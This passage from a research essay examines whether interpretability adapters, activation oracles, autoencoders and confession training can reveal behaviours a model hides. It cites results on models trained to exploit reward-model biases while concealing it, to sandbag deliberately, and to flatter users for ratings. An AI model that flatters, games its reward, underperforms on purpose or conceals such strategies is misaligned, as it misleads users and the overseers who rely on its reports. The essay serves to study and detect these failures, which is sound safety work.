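| Activation oracle, open models | A fact learned about a fictional person | About 14% |
| Activation oracle, Claude Haiku 3.5 | A fact learned about a fictional person | 35% |
| Adapter used by an investigating AI agent | A concealed behaviour, with ten guesses | 59% |
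| Adapter with a program that summarises its answers | Obedience to encrypted harmful requests, with five guesses | 57.8% |

These results are good compared with those of earlier tools. The best earlier method of reading a model's internal states found the secret word 4% of the time. The agent that scored 59% was tested on a benchmark of 56 models trained not to admit their behaviour, where agents using other tools succeeded at most 53% of the time. A supervisor would still often get a wrong answer, and Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles frequently guess wrongly and have not learned to express uncertainty.

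The adapters also produce false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues attached one to the original model, which had no planted behaviour, the model often described behaviours from the adapter's training set. In a test for deliberate underperformance, two models that underperformed on purpose reported it in 33.0% of responses with the adapter attached, and comparable models that did not reported it in 15.8%. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose.

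Even when an oracle answers correctly, it may have used the internal activity only to reconstruct the text that the model was reading, and then answered from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes the oracles hard to evaluate. The café owner's supervisor would learn nothing from such an oracle that she couldn't learn from the transcript.

Natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of tool, don't need labelled answers. One network describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that these tools do more than repeat the text a model is given. It applied the same autoencoder to three copies of a model, each hiding a different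 word. The copies received identical text, but the autoencoder gave a different answer for each.

A description can identify a piece of activity well enough to help reconstruct it without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right piece of activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better at sorting the same activity into categories. This gap between identifying and explaining is the main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Descriptions can also contain more made-up content as training continues. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) slowed this increase by having the second network predict the whole range of activity that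 a description could fit.

One of Shenoy and colleagues' tests is the closest to the case of the flattering assistant. It used a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit a reward model's biases and to conceal that it was doing so. With the adapter attached, the model admitted to 16 of 52 habits it had learned for exploiting those biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. But it never said that it was trying to earn high scores. If the café owner's assistant behaved the same way, a supervisor might learn that it praises people's courage but not that it does so because praise raises its ratings.

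### When the scorer shares the bias

Barak and colleagues' argument for confessions depends on two probabilities. Let *h* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and *d* the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more only if

*h* > *d*

In the letter-writing task, *h* was high because the judge could easily check the confession. Suppose the assistant instead confesses that it praised the café owner because praise earns high ratings. The judge sees only the conversation and the confession. If the judge likes the answer for the same reason the owner did, it may consider the praise deserved. It might then accept the confession 40% of the time and a denial 80% of the time, and training would teach the assistant to deny that it flatters.

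The denial may not be a lie. If the assistant flatters by reflex, it has no better explanation than that the plan deserved praise, and training rewards it for saying so. Over time it would learn to give whatever explanation its judge finds convincing, like the reporter that predicts what a person would believe. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) treats this kind of problem as reward hacking in explanations and proposes reducing it with causal attribution, which is evidence of what produced the answer.

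A confession may still help a biased judge if it includes something the judge can check. The assistant could say it dropped a warning about the rent, and a judge who enjoyed the praise might then notice what was missing. This works only if the assistant has some record of the warning.

Even an unbiased judge can train a model that doesn't understand its own methods to make up explanations. If a correct explanation earns one point and both a wrong explanation and "I don't know" earn nothing, the model scores best by always guessing. The developer could give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but a model that was hiding its strategy could claim the same credit, so the developer would need to know when the ignorance was real.

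### Training on planted strategies

Developers can avoid relying on a judge by deliberately training strategies into models, as Shenoy and colleagues did with behaviours. They could train some copies of the café owner's assistant on simulated users who enjoy warmth and others on simulated users who get better information from warm answers, then teach a reporter to identify what had worked for each copy. The developers would know the correct answer from how they designed the users, so it wouldn't matter whether a judge also enjoyed flattery. If all the copies became equally warm, the reporter couldn't succeed just by recognising their style.

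The results with planted behaviours suggest that such training can carry over to new cases. Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter without encrypted messages, yet it helped to reveal that some models obeyed encrypted harmful requests. More varied training also helped. When they increased the number of kinds of behaviour in training from one to seven, using a smaller model, adapters described 64.4% of unseen behaviours of those kinds, up from 20.5%. On the benchmark of concealed behaviours, the rate rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five kinds and then stopped improving.

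Most of those behaviours were also planted, so they provide only limited evidence about strategies that nobody planted. The reward-exploiting model reported 16 habits, one of which had developed as a by-product of its training. Turpin and colleagues also left three cues out of the reinforcement learning, and the model learned to follow them anyway. With their remedy, 15% of its answers followed one of these cues without mentioning it, compared with 63% without the remedy. In both cases, though, the researchers knew in advance which behaviour to check for, and Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that the cues they tested were fairly similar to those in the fine-tuning.

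The adapters did much worse with behaviour that was already in a model when adapter training began. In one comparison, they reported a behaviour in 22 to 26% of responses if the researchers had added it afterwards, but in 8 to 10% if it had been there from the start. This could be a problem for a company whose assistant already flatters people. If the company has kept a copy of the assistant from before it was trained on user ratings, it could train the adapter on that copy and then attach it to the current version. But training on ratings changes many things at once, and in the one model that had dozens of habits, the researchers' adapter revealed less than a third of them.

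Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to describe. Shenoy and colleagues made most of theirs by instructing a model to behave in a certain way and training a copy on the results, so each behaviour began as a short description, unlike flattery that an assistant learns from ratings. Even very small adapters worked fairly well, and the researchers conclude that the adapters bring out information the model already holds in an accessible form. This is encouraging for cases where an assistant represents its means but doesn't report them, but it gives little reason to expect a true account of means the assistant doesn't represent.

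None of these experiments tested a model's reports about a strategy that it had learned from real users' ratings and whose means nobody knew beforehand. A company could run such a test. For example, if an assistant reports that praise accounts for most of its rating, the company could remove the praise from a random half of the assistant's answers, keep the information the same, and measure how far their ratings fall. The result would show whether the report was right, even if it was only a guess.
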